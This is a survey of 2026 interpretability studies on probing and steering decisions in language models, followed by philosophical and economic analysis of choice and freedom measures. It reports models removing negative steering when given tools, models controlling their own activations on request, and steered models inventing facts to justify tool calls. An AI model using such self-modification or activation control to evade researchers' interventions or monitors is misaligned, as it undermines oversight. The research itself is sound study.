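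A larger study suggests that changing a single latent rarely changes the answer to a multiple-choice question. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict mistakes in two small Gemma 3 models. They filtered out latents that mainly tracked the format or topic, then set each remaining latent to zero or to its average, or increased it. The answer changed in about 0.25% of 41,280 trials on tokens in the questions and options.

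The chosen latents still had somewhat more influence than random active ones. They shifted the score difference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random latents. But at the last token of the prompt, random latents had the larger effect (0.237 against 0.154). The sign of the effect often changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. They changed only one latent at a time, so these results don't rule out a larger effect from changing several redundant latents together.

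In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated whole sets of units, which can reveal effects that ablating one unit at a time misses. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The set for each task contained the units selected in at least half of its examples.

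| Unit | Share of an example's units that belong to the task's set (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own set instead of another task's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

A model appears to use the same large components for almost everything, but mostly different neurons for different examples of the same task. Latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. The number of units used for a task therefore depends on the type of unit and on whether a unit has to matter in every example, half of them or just one. The researchers chose the 10% figure, so the study doesn't estimate how many units each example needs. Two ways of estimating the effects also gave largely different sets of neurons for the same task, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16.

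### The layer and token matter too

A model can use a direction at some layers and token positions but not at others. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, studied questions such as what month is two months from March. To steer the model towards another month, they added the difference between the average activations for the two months. Steering the token for the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while steering the last token worked mainly in the final third. This makes sense if attention has copied the relevant information to the last token by the final third. A probe might still find the month in the original token there, even though changing it no longer affects the answer.

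Haim and McNamee also changed an activation's direction and length separately. Changing the direction of the last token's activation in later layers altered the answer, while changing only its length had little effect at any layer. The small effect of length is expected at the final layer, because doubling an activation there doubles every word's score and leaves their order the same. The comparison would be fairer if both changes were the same size.

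Changing only the direction of the starting-month token failed at every layer. The paper concludes that directions in early layers can carry decodable information without controlling the prediction. But this intervention replaced the token's whole direction, including any information about the number of months to add. Losing that information could also explain the failure.

### Controls for a sound result

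To show that a particular direction matters, researchers need to compare steering in that direction with equally strong steering in random directions. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, strong steering in random directions reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third, so a difference from unsteered text is not enough to show that the chosen direction matters.

A control for ablation should remove about as much from the activation as the ablation does. Removing the same number of random directions isn't a fair comparison because it can remove much less. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds an average of 1/4,096 of the variance, while the chosen direction might hold several percent. In studies of latents, the control latents should also be active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

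Researchers should test several steering strengths, from one with no visible effect to one that damages the text, and steer both along the direction and against it. If steering one way increases a behaviour and steering the other way reduces it, the model is probably responding to the direction itself. If both reduce it, as with Qwen's disclaimers, the steering may be damaging the text or producing a different behaviour.

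Measuring fluency also takes more than one check. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen's disclaimer latent at +500, a standard detector for repeated words found no broken responses, although word variety had fallen to 46% of its normal level. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so a low prediction loss doesn't prove that a response is fluent. Researchers should measure repeated phrases and word variety, and read a sample of the responses.

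Comparing steering under two prompts requires the same direction, layer, type of token and dose relative to the length of the activation. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation length was about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so a dose of 10 would be tiny in Qwen but large in Llama. Lengths can also differ between prompts. If a direction changes the output under one prompt but not the other, this is good evidence that the model uses it differently only if random directions don't show a similar gap.

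## What experiments on decisions inside models have found

Researchers have used probes and steering to study how models decide whether to call a tool, which of two documents to follow and which task to do. These experiments usually show that probes can decode a decision, often before the model states it, and that steering can change it. There is much less evidence that models normally use the probed or steered directions to decide. In the study that tested this most directly, removing the direction changed almost none of the model's choices.

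### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning before they act. Each prompt contained a request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup, though sometimes the list was empty or had nothing suitable. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and token position to predict from that single activation whether the model would eventually call a tool. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

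Just before the reasoning began, AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because reasoning introduces uncertainty, but it could also occur because the tokens differ between responses. Every prompt ends with the same marker, so activations there differ only because of the preceding text. A little way into the reasoning, one response may be at "weather" and another at "the", which makes the decision harder to read. A more direct test of whether the model had become less sure would be to stop its reasoning at several points and make it decide immediately.

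The researchers also steered the models along the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other responses. The table shows how many decisions flipped at the highest steering strength, out of 100 in each case. (Their own summary gives the range as 7–79%.)

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
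| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general damage is a poor explanation for these results.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When Qwen was asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally replied that it couldn't. When steered, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. On When2Call, two judge models gave the same classification to 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of those, they judged that Qwen had invented facts, values or user intentions to justify the call.

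### Does early predictability show commitment?

The activation before any reasoning depends only on the prompt, so if a model answered the same prompt ten times and called a tool in seven, that activation would be the same all ten times. A probe on that activation can at best estimate how likely a tool call is, given the prompt. When the list of tools is empty, the probe could succeed just by detecting the empty list.

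The probes show that information about the likely decision is already present in a simple form at the start. This still isn't trivial, because a prompt can determine an answer that no probe could read from the first activations. A long multiplication has only one correct answer, but a model that needs to work it out in writing won't have it at the start. *Commitment* is a stronger claim, because it means the decision would stay the same if the reasoning were different. The early probe agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning in just over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe was wrong or the model's leaning changed.

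The steering results are also inconclusive. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector throughout the prompt and the response, so some decisions may have flipped because of steering at the moment of decision rather than a change to the model's initial state.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested commitment more directly. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes/no questions and trained probes on the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For questions the models had answered correctly, they then either replaced the written reasoning with "..." or edited it to imply the wrong answer. The table shows the range across the five models.

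| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results are the most informative. The probes were almost perfect and the models rarely needed their reasoning, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers. Cox and colleagues conclude that models form such answers early but hold them "defeasibly", meaning later text can override them.

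On the logic tasks, removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer, even though the probes were weakest there. A model can still work out an answer when it has to give one, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model had already settled on it.

It's also unclear whether the probes detect a decision or just the property that the question asks about. When Cox and colleagues applied the models' final scoring matrix to the probe directions, many of the top-scoring words expressed concepts such as "impossible" and "inappropriate".

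Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions at right angles to it, but the random directions also flipped many, generally levelling off near 50%. With two possible answers, a model too damaged to reason will guess, and half of its guesses will differ from its original answer. A flip rate of 50% would therefore be weak evidence here, though it would be strong evidence in the tool experiment, where the control direction flipped nothing. A judge model also found signs of damage in a random sample of 200 responses that had flipped to a wrong answer, of which 108 contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

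Steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on their written reasoning. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS out of their steering tests because it is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few specialised blocks, and they thought it needed a different steering technique. Steering may therefore have failed because of the model's design rather than how it makes decisions.

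### Choosing between conflicting documents

Some decisions become readable much later. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model a question and two documents with conflicting answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. A direction in layer 13 predicted which document the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.99, but only when they averaged activations over the tokens around the answer. Probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response were much weaker.

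This fits the idea that early probes mostly measure how strongly a prompt favours one answer. Here the model followed each document about half the time, so an early probe may have had little to detect.

The probe at the answer still worked when the two answers looked similar and when the documents swapped places, which suggests that it detects a choice of source rather than just the answer's words. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the answer. In 200 trials, steering one way raised the share of answers from Document 2 from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where steering flipped 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

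Assefa and Cho also found about 156 neurons in Qwen whose contributions predicted the choice. Together, these neurons pushed the residual stream towards one end of the source-choice direction or the other, depending on the document. The study therefore shows that the decision is decodable and reachable, and also measures it in the coded sense, with neurons as the dictionary. But these are the neurons that help predict the decision, and the model may need more or fewer to make it.

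Even in a one-line answer, mentioning the disagreement seems to be a separate internal decision from choosing a document. The model mentioned it in only 35.3% of responses, even when the prompt asked it to describe any disagreement. The direction that best predicted a mention was in layer 17, and it was readable before the response began, earlier than the choice of document. Steering along two directions linked to disclosure made the model mention the disagreement in 46 of 109 cases where it had ignored the request.

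### Choosing between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours a task, whatever the task is about. They call this an *evaluative* representation, such as representing ice cream as good, as opposed to a descriptive one, such as representing it as cold.

They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, including maths problems, stories and harmful requests, and let the models choose which to complete. They then gave each task a number, its *utility*, chosen to fit these choices as well as possible. In a simple version of such a model, the chance of choosing task A over task B is

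Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where μ is a task's utility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 84% and a lead of 2 gives 98%.

#### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from a prompt that contained only that task, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which of two options the model was about to name. They call the probe's direction the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

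A probe could predict the utilities well just by recognising maths problems, if the model prefers maths. To check for this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a *text encoder*, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content. The second probe predicted the utilities less well than the first, especially on new topics.

A stronger test is to change what the model prefers while keeping the tasks the same. When the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and other named subjects had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The researchers also gave Gemma the role of a character who enjoys cruelty. They placed ready-made replies in the model's turn, some fulfilling harmful requests and others harmless ones, and compared the average scores.

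| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the gap in the preference vector's scores reversed, while the gap in the text encoder's scores only shrank, by about two thirds. Gilg and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector tracks what the current persona prefers rather than what the text is about. But the difference is partly one of degree, because both gaps moved in the same direction. The vector's gap also reversed clearly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it shrank towards zero without reversing. The encoder's gap did reverse in another test, in which the prompt told the model to lie about facts.

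#### Transfer between personas

The researchers then applied the probe to six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's choices better than the default assistant's utilities did, which suggests it had learned more than the assistant's own preferences. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities and +0.24 with the probe's predictions.

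This shows some sharing between personas, though not much for the evil persona, where a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. When the researchers trained probes on each of the six personas and tested them on the others, the predictions correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona used for training (0.67 on average) than with those of the persona being tested (0.43). Probes barely transferred between the default assistant and a version of Qwen trained further to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 in the two directions. However, some transfer remained in smaller Llama models trained to have particular characters.

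#### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. At layer 23, changing the vector's strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation length raised the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions had no effect. The same vector raised this probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average for the six other personas.

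An earlier forum report from the same project found that steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, most likely because the experiment used the direction from layer 31, where the probe was most accurate. When Gilg and colleagues later tried 20 layers, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. By layer 31, the relevant information has probably moved to the end of the prompt, as it seemed to in Haim and McNamee's questions about months.

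A patching experiment supports this explanation. The researchers ran each pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other. They tested whether a model that preferred the task in position B of the source prompt would then choose whatever was in position B of the other prompt. Copying at every layer changed the choice in 57% of cases. Copying at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed the choice more than half the time in layers 28–34, and stopped working at layer 35.

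In a follow-up on 200 prompts, patching changed about 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, but 31% when the receiving prompt contained unrelated tasks. The activations therefore seem to encode both the preferred position and the preferred task. This is evidence that the model uses the information at that token, but because the researchers replaced whole activations, it doesn't show how many directions are involved.

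#### Reachable, but not necessary

When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token, 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. The vector is decodable and reachable, but by this test it isn't necessary for Gemma's choices. The researchers think the choice is probably spread over many other directions. After removing the vector, they could still train new probes that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though not on new ones.

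In their control, removing one random direction out of 5,376 changed roughly 4–25% of choices, surprisingly more than removing the preference vector did. This fits poorly with another explanation they consider, that removing any single direction is too small a change to matter.

Gilg and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the vector might also work by making a task more prominent rather than more attractive. But prominence alone wouldn't easily explain another of their results, that strong positive steering made the model turn down work as beneath it when there was no pair of tasks to choose from.

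The probe was more accurate in Qwen 3.5 122B than in Gemma, but the same kind of steering moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The test used ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen is another mixture-of-experts model. Still, this is a clear example of a preference that a probe can decode accurately but that steering along the decoded direction barely changes.

### Choices after the steering has stopped

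In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering a model can affect a choice it makes after the steering has ended. They built a vector from the difference between activations on passages about good states, such as contentment, and passages about bad ones, such as dread. They then told the model it was visiting two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences each time. The researchers steered it during visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

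More positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone. But it also made the model write more cheerfully about the zone, and those words were still in the conversation when it chose.

To separate the two effects, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the passages without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again, with steering on only during the passages about one zone. The text was the same in every condition, and only the *KV cache* differed. This is where a model stores results from earlier tokens for its attention layers to use later.

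They measured preference by the margin

ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would give a margin of ln 2, or about 0.69. The margin rose with the steering dose in five of the seven models, with weak or inconsistent results in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it.

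The steering seems to have changed how the model represented the zone, rather than recording how the model had felt there. Steering passages about visits by a person called Maya shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone.

In versions of OLMo-2-32B saved during training, the effect was small at first and grew mainly during preference training, when the model learns which of two answers to favour. The vector was almost the same at every stage, so training seems to have linked an existing direction to the model's choices.

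Berg and Kaiser also gave the final OLMo model tools to change or remove the steering, without saying what the steering did. The model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. It rarely gave itself positive steering.

These results are evidence that the direction can be reached, including in ways that don't show up in the text. The researchers added the valence themselves, so the results don't show that models use this direction when nobody steers them. Berg and Kaiser also say their results can't establish whether the models experience anything.

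### Changing internal states on request

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could change their own activations when asked. Lindsey asked each model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the model's activations on the sentence aligned with a vector for that word.

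The alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, but it was above its normal level in both cases. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. The basic result held in every model tested, regardless of capability.

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. All of them could strengthen a concept on request, and when told not to think about it, most could bring it back down to the level it had without any instruction. The second instruction is a useful control because it also names the concept. If mentioning bread were enough to raise the reading, "do not think about bread" would raise it too.

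Nearly all the models could also adjust the concept's strength when asked to think about it at one of four intensity levels. They could concentrate it at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, most reliably at the end. No model could confine it to a particular layer. The effect was strongest on punctuation and words such as "the", perhaps because copying the sentence correctly requires less of the activation there.

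Kowalski and colleagues combined six such measures into a score from 0 to 1. The models scored from 0.06 to 0.54, with Llama 3.1 8B the highest. Larger models did not score higher, and within most model families newer models tended to score lower. In two OLMo models, the score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training explicitly taught this skill. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) also reports some control, but treats it as a separate question from whether models can introspect.

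These studies measure decodability, since they show that a reading along one direction can distinguish the instructions. The direction is also occupied across the full set of prompts. But the models copied nearly the same sentence under either instruction, so the concept had little visible effect on what they wrote. In a harder test, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials after being told to think about a named concept at the same time. The concept remained detectable on all but perhaps the hardest problems, and the model's accuracy was about the same as without the instruction.

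## Whether more active directions would mean more choice

It is tempting to read a higher count of active directions as a sign that a model has more choice. That inference depends on four premises:

1. The tool counts active directions.
2. More active directions mean that the model represents more alternatives.
3. More represented alternatives mean that more alternatives are open to the model.
4. A model that selects among open alternatives is choosing.

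Each premise has counterexamples. Philosophers and economists have also tried to measure freedom by counting options, and their objections to that method apply to counting active directions too.

### Do active directions represent alternatives?

The first premise often doesn't hold for existing tools. The designer of a top-k SAE sets the number of active features in advance, and a dimension estimate can rise or fall with the number of distinct words in the sample.

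Even a perfect count of active directions would not measure how many alternatives the model has, because many directions represent features of the existing text, such as its topic or how far along the sentence is. Shuffling the words of a text can also raise its estimated dimension without giving the model more possible answers.

A model can also choose among many answers using a single direction. Suppose it picks the answer with the highest score, and answers A, B and C have scores of −h, 0.5 and h, where h is the activation's position along that direction. The model picks A when h is −1, B when h is 0 and C when h is 1. Further answers whose scores rise or fall at other rates could each have the highest score over some range of h, so the model could choose among any number of answers this way. Adding 50 directions that track grammar and tone would raise the number of active directions to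 51 without adding an answer.

### Are represented alternatives open?

People can be wrong about which options they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes Fred, who feels he can resist a cigarette but can't, and his sister Fanny, who feels she can't resist one but could with a little effort.

Two people can also have the same list of options without being equally free to take them. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses Côté's example of Regina, who is good at resisting temptation, and Willy, whose urges nearly always override his plans. A measure based only on the list would rate them equally free. Similarly, a model told never to answer in German may represent German because the instruction mentions it, but be very unlikely to answer in it.

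Another problem is that dimension estimates describe how activations differ between inputs. A model whose activations occupy 30 dimensions over 1,000 prompts responds differently to different prompts, but it didn't necessarily have 30 dimensions of alternatives for any one of them.

Apart from small rounding differences, the weights and the tokens so far fix every activation and the score of each possible next token. Chance enters when the software draws a token from those scores, and that token then affects later activations. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the usual drawing rule is equivalent to picking the token with the highest value of

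uᵢ + τεᵢ

where uᵢ is the token's score, εᵢ is random noise and τ is a setting called *temperature*. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ). At a temperature near zero, the top-scoring token nearly always wins, while at a very high temperature all tokens become almost equally likely.

The number of open alternatives therefore depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix the weights, the prompt and the random noise, only one output is possible. If we let the noise vary, many are possible, though most are very unlikely. If we fix only the weights, the model could produce any output that some prompt would elicit. The Encyclopedia describes the same ambiguity for people. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger could have refused, in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to refuse. But if we hold fixed that he was rational and valued his life more than his money, he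 arguably had no other option.

### What would make a selection a choice?

A tossed coin lands on one of two possible outcomes but doesn't choose it, so even a minimal definition of choice needs more than selection. It could require that a system has alternatives, evaluates them, and would have reached a different outcome if it had evaluated them differently. A chess program that scores every legal move and plays the best one meets this definition, even if it always plays the same move in the same position.

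Stronger definitions of choice add further conditions, such as that the chooser endorses the desire they act on. A smoker who gives in to a craving makes a choice in the minimal sense, because the stronger desire determines the action, but the smoker may wish they had not acted on it. To meet this condition, a model would need to evaluate its own preferences in a way that affects what it does. A single direction could carry that evaluation, so a high count of active directions is not evidence of it either.

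Another possible condition is the ability to do otherwise. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out the classic argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, earlier causes necessitate every action, so nobody could have acted differently, and free will requires that they could have. *Compatibilists*, who think we can have free will even if determinism is true, usually deny either that determinism removes the ability to act differently or that free will requires it. Some say that "she could have acted otherwise" means only that she would have done so if she had wanted to. In that sense the chess program could have played another move, because it would have if its scores had been different.

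Random sampling doesn't obviously help a model meet this condition. It makes several outputs possible from the same scores, but the differences between them come from the random draw rather than the model's evaluation.

### Frankfurt's case against requiring alternatives

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In its best-known example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide to do it, for example by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt argues that he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence played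 no part in what he did.

One reply is that Jones did have a small alternative. Black needs some earlier sign of what Jones will decide, such as the facial twitch Frankfurt suggests in a footnote. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains that defenders of the principle say Jones could have given a different sign. Frankfurt's supporters answer that an involuntary twitch is too slight to make someone responsible. Other philosophers hold that an event counts as an action only if the person could have avoided it. That view implies that nobody acts in a fully determined world, which many find hard to accept.

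Frankfurt's argument is about moral responsibility, and a model could choose in the minimal sense without being responsible for anything. But a similar case can be built for a model's choices. Suppose a monitor reads a model's activations and steers them towards answer B whenever they lean towards A. On some prompt the model leans towards B, so the monitor does nothing. The model could only have answered B, yet it did so because of its own evaluation, just as it would have without the monitor. If this is a choice, a model can choose even when only one outcome is open to it.

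Another of Frankfurt's examples closely matches the difference between used and reachable directions. A man decides to do something and then receives a threat that would have been enough to make him do it. Frankfurt says that if the man acts only on his earlier decision, the threat doesn't explain his action, even though the threat could have caused the action. Similarly, steering can show that a direction could produce a decision, but it can't show that the direction actually produced it.

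### Measuring freedom by counting options

Economists have studied how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms lead to simple counting:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
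- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

To see why, compare {a, b} with {c, d}. The sets {a} and {c} rank equally, so they still rank equally after b is added to both, giving {a, b} and {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also rank equally, so adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} rank equally. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally, assuming that two sets ranked equally with a third are ranked equally with each other. A similar argument works for larger sets, and the second axiom ensures that a larger set always ranks higher.

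Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, found that the first axiom largely determines the ranking. With weaker versions of the other two, the only possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. If the limit is one, all sets are equal. The first axiom is also the hardest to apply to directions, because it would treat a direction that controls whether a model helps with a crime as equal to one that controls whether it uses a comma.

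#### Near-identical options

Pattanaik and Xu thought their result was too naive to accept. In their example, which van Hees (2004) repeats in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, a train alone and a blue car alone offer equal freedom. Adding a red car to both must keep them equal, so {train, red car} offers as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. But the second set seems to offer less choice, because its options are almost the same.

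Feature splitting causes the same problem for counts of latents, as in the earlier example of poodles and beagles. The participation ratio partly avoids it. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 1.1 instead of 2. However, the ratio depends on whether directions vary together, not on whether they represent similar things. A direction for trains and a direction for cars might be highly correlated because both are active when the topic is travel. The ratio would then be little more than 1, even though trains and cars are very different options.

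The counting rule is hard to repair by adding a measure of difference. One proposal ranks sets of options by the greatest distance between any two options. Van Hees objects that, under this ranking, a person allowed to express only far-left and far-right opinions would have as much freedom of speech as someone who could also express everything in between. Dimension estimates can have a similar flaw. The participation ratio is 1 whether activations lie at the two ends of a line or at a hundred points along it.

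Van Hees also tried a more careful rule. If two sets offer equal freedom and both gain the same option, the set whose options are less like the new one should gain more freedom. If one set already offers more freedom, it should stay ahead unless the new option is more like its existing options than like the other set's. For example, the options could be holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, with a new holiday's difference from a set measured as the gap in length between it and the closest holiday in the set.

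- {1} and {4} start equal. Adding 3 helps {1} more, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Holiday 2 is one week away from both sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
- Adding 2 first helps {4} more, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. Holiday 3 is one week away from both sets, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

The two results contradict each other, so no ranking can follow the rule. Van Hees found a similar contradiction when using the gap to the furthest option in the set. This suggests that weighting active directions by how different they are would not be a simple fix, though it doesn't rule out every measure of diversity.

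#### The value of options

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options, because the count ignores how good the options are. Ten terrible jobs don't obviously offer more freedom than two good ones. A count of reachable directions has the same flaw, because it includes directions in which a push would turn the model's answer into nonsense.

At the other extreme, we could rank a set only by its best option. Foster's example is a graduate called Jill whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, a society that lets her be nothing but a civil engineer gives her as much freedom as one that offers her every career. Dowding and John describe the dilemma in *The value of choice in public policy*: counting options seems wrong, but focusing on better options turns a measure of choice into a measure of welfare. Foster discusses several compromises.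 One averages the two rankings, and another values variety because people may not yet know what they will want.

Rankings based on preferences are also unreliable when people learn to want what they can get. In an example from *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023), Bob wants to be a doctor, but comes to prefer farming after a new government closes the medical schools. A ranking based on his new preferences would show no loss of freedom. Costella argues that preferences can still be a sound basis for ranking freedom if they are used to judge what each option adds to a person's ability to express their values by choosing.

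The problem may be worse for models, because developers can change a model's preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster (a different Foster) trained a Llama model towards two chosen attitudes to financial risk, and its later choices closely matched both targets. If freedom meant being able to get what you prefer, a developer could increase a model's freedom by training it to prefer whatever it was already allowed to do.

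Counting options also assumes that the chooser controls which one results, a point Foster credits to Bossert. A model that samples its answers doesn't have that control. Suppose two good answers have scores of 2 each and 1,000 poor ones have scores of −3 each. At a temperature of 1, the model would give a poor answer 77% of the time. Adding options can therefore make a high-scoring answer less likely.

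### Measures closer to choice

A simple alternative is to run the same prompt many times and measure the spread of outcomes, usually as entropy in bits. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 if two outcomes are equally common. This measures outcomes instead of directions, but it depends on the temperature. If two tasks have scores of 3 and 2, the entropy is close to 0 at a temperature of 0.1, 0.84 bits at 1 and almost 1 bit at 10, even though the scores don't change.

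*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent can influence what it later observes. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives a one-step version:

max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is what the agent's sensors detect next. I is the *mutual information*, which is how many bits of information A provides about S′, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two simplest cases. Empowerment is zero if actions have no effect, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states.

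Empowerment is closely related to counting directions in the special case where outcomes depend on actions through weighted sums plus noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this case by finding the independent directions in which actions affect the outcome and dividing a limited amount of effort among them. With noise of variance 1, a direction with sensitivity σ and effort P adds ½ log₂(1 + σ²P) bits. Suppose the sensitivities are 3, 1 and 0, the singular values from the earlier Jacobian example. If the total effort is 0.5, it is best to put it all into the first direction, which gives 1.2 bits. If it is 10, it is best to divide it between the first two, which gives 4.1 bits. The number of directions worth using therefore depends on the total effort as well as the system.

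These directions run from actions to their effects on the world, so they don't describe how the agent decides. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do, not what it does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise treats it as a way to score a situation, not to predict behaviour. The paper also gives the measure's upper limit, which is the number of steps times log₂ of the number of possible actions. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, the limit is about 16 bits per token under every prompt. The actual value depends on what the tokens can affect, and finding it usually takes a lot of computation.

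*Revealed preference* tests check whether an agent's choices are consistent. If it prefers writing a poem to writing a summary, and writing a summary to doing arithmetic, it should also prefer writing a poem to doing arithmetic, because the opposite choice would form a cycle.

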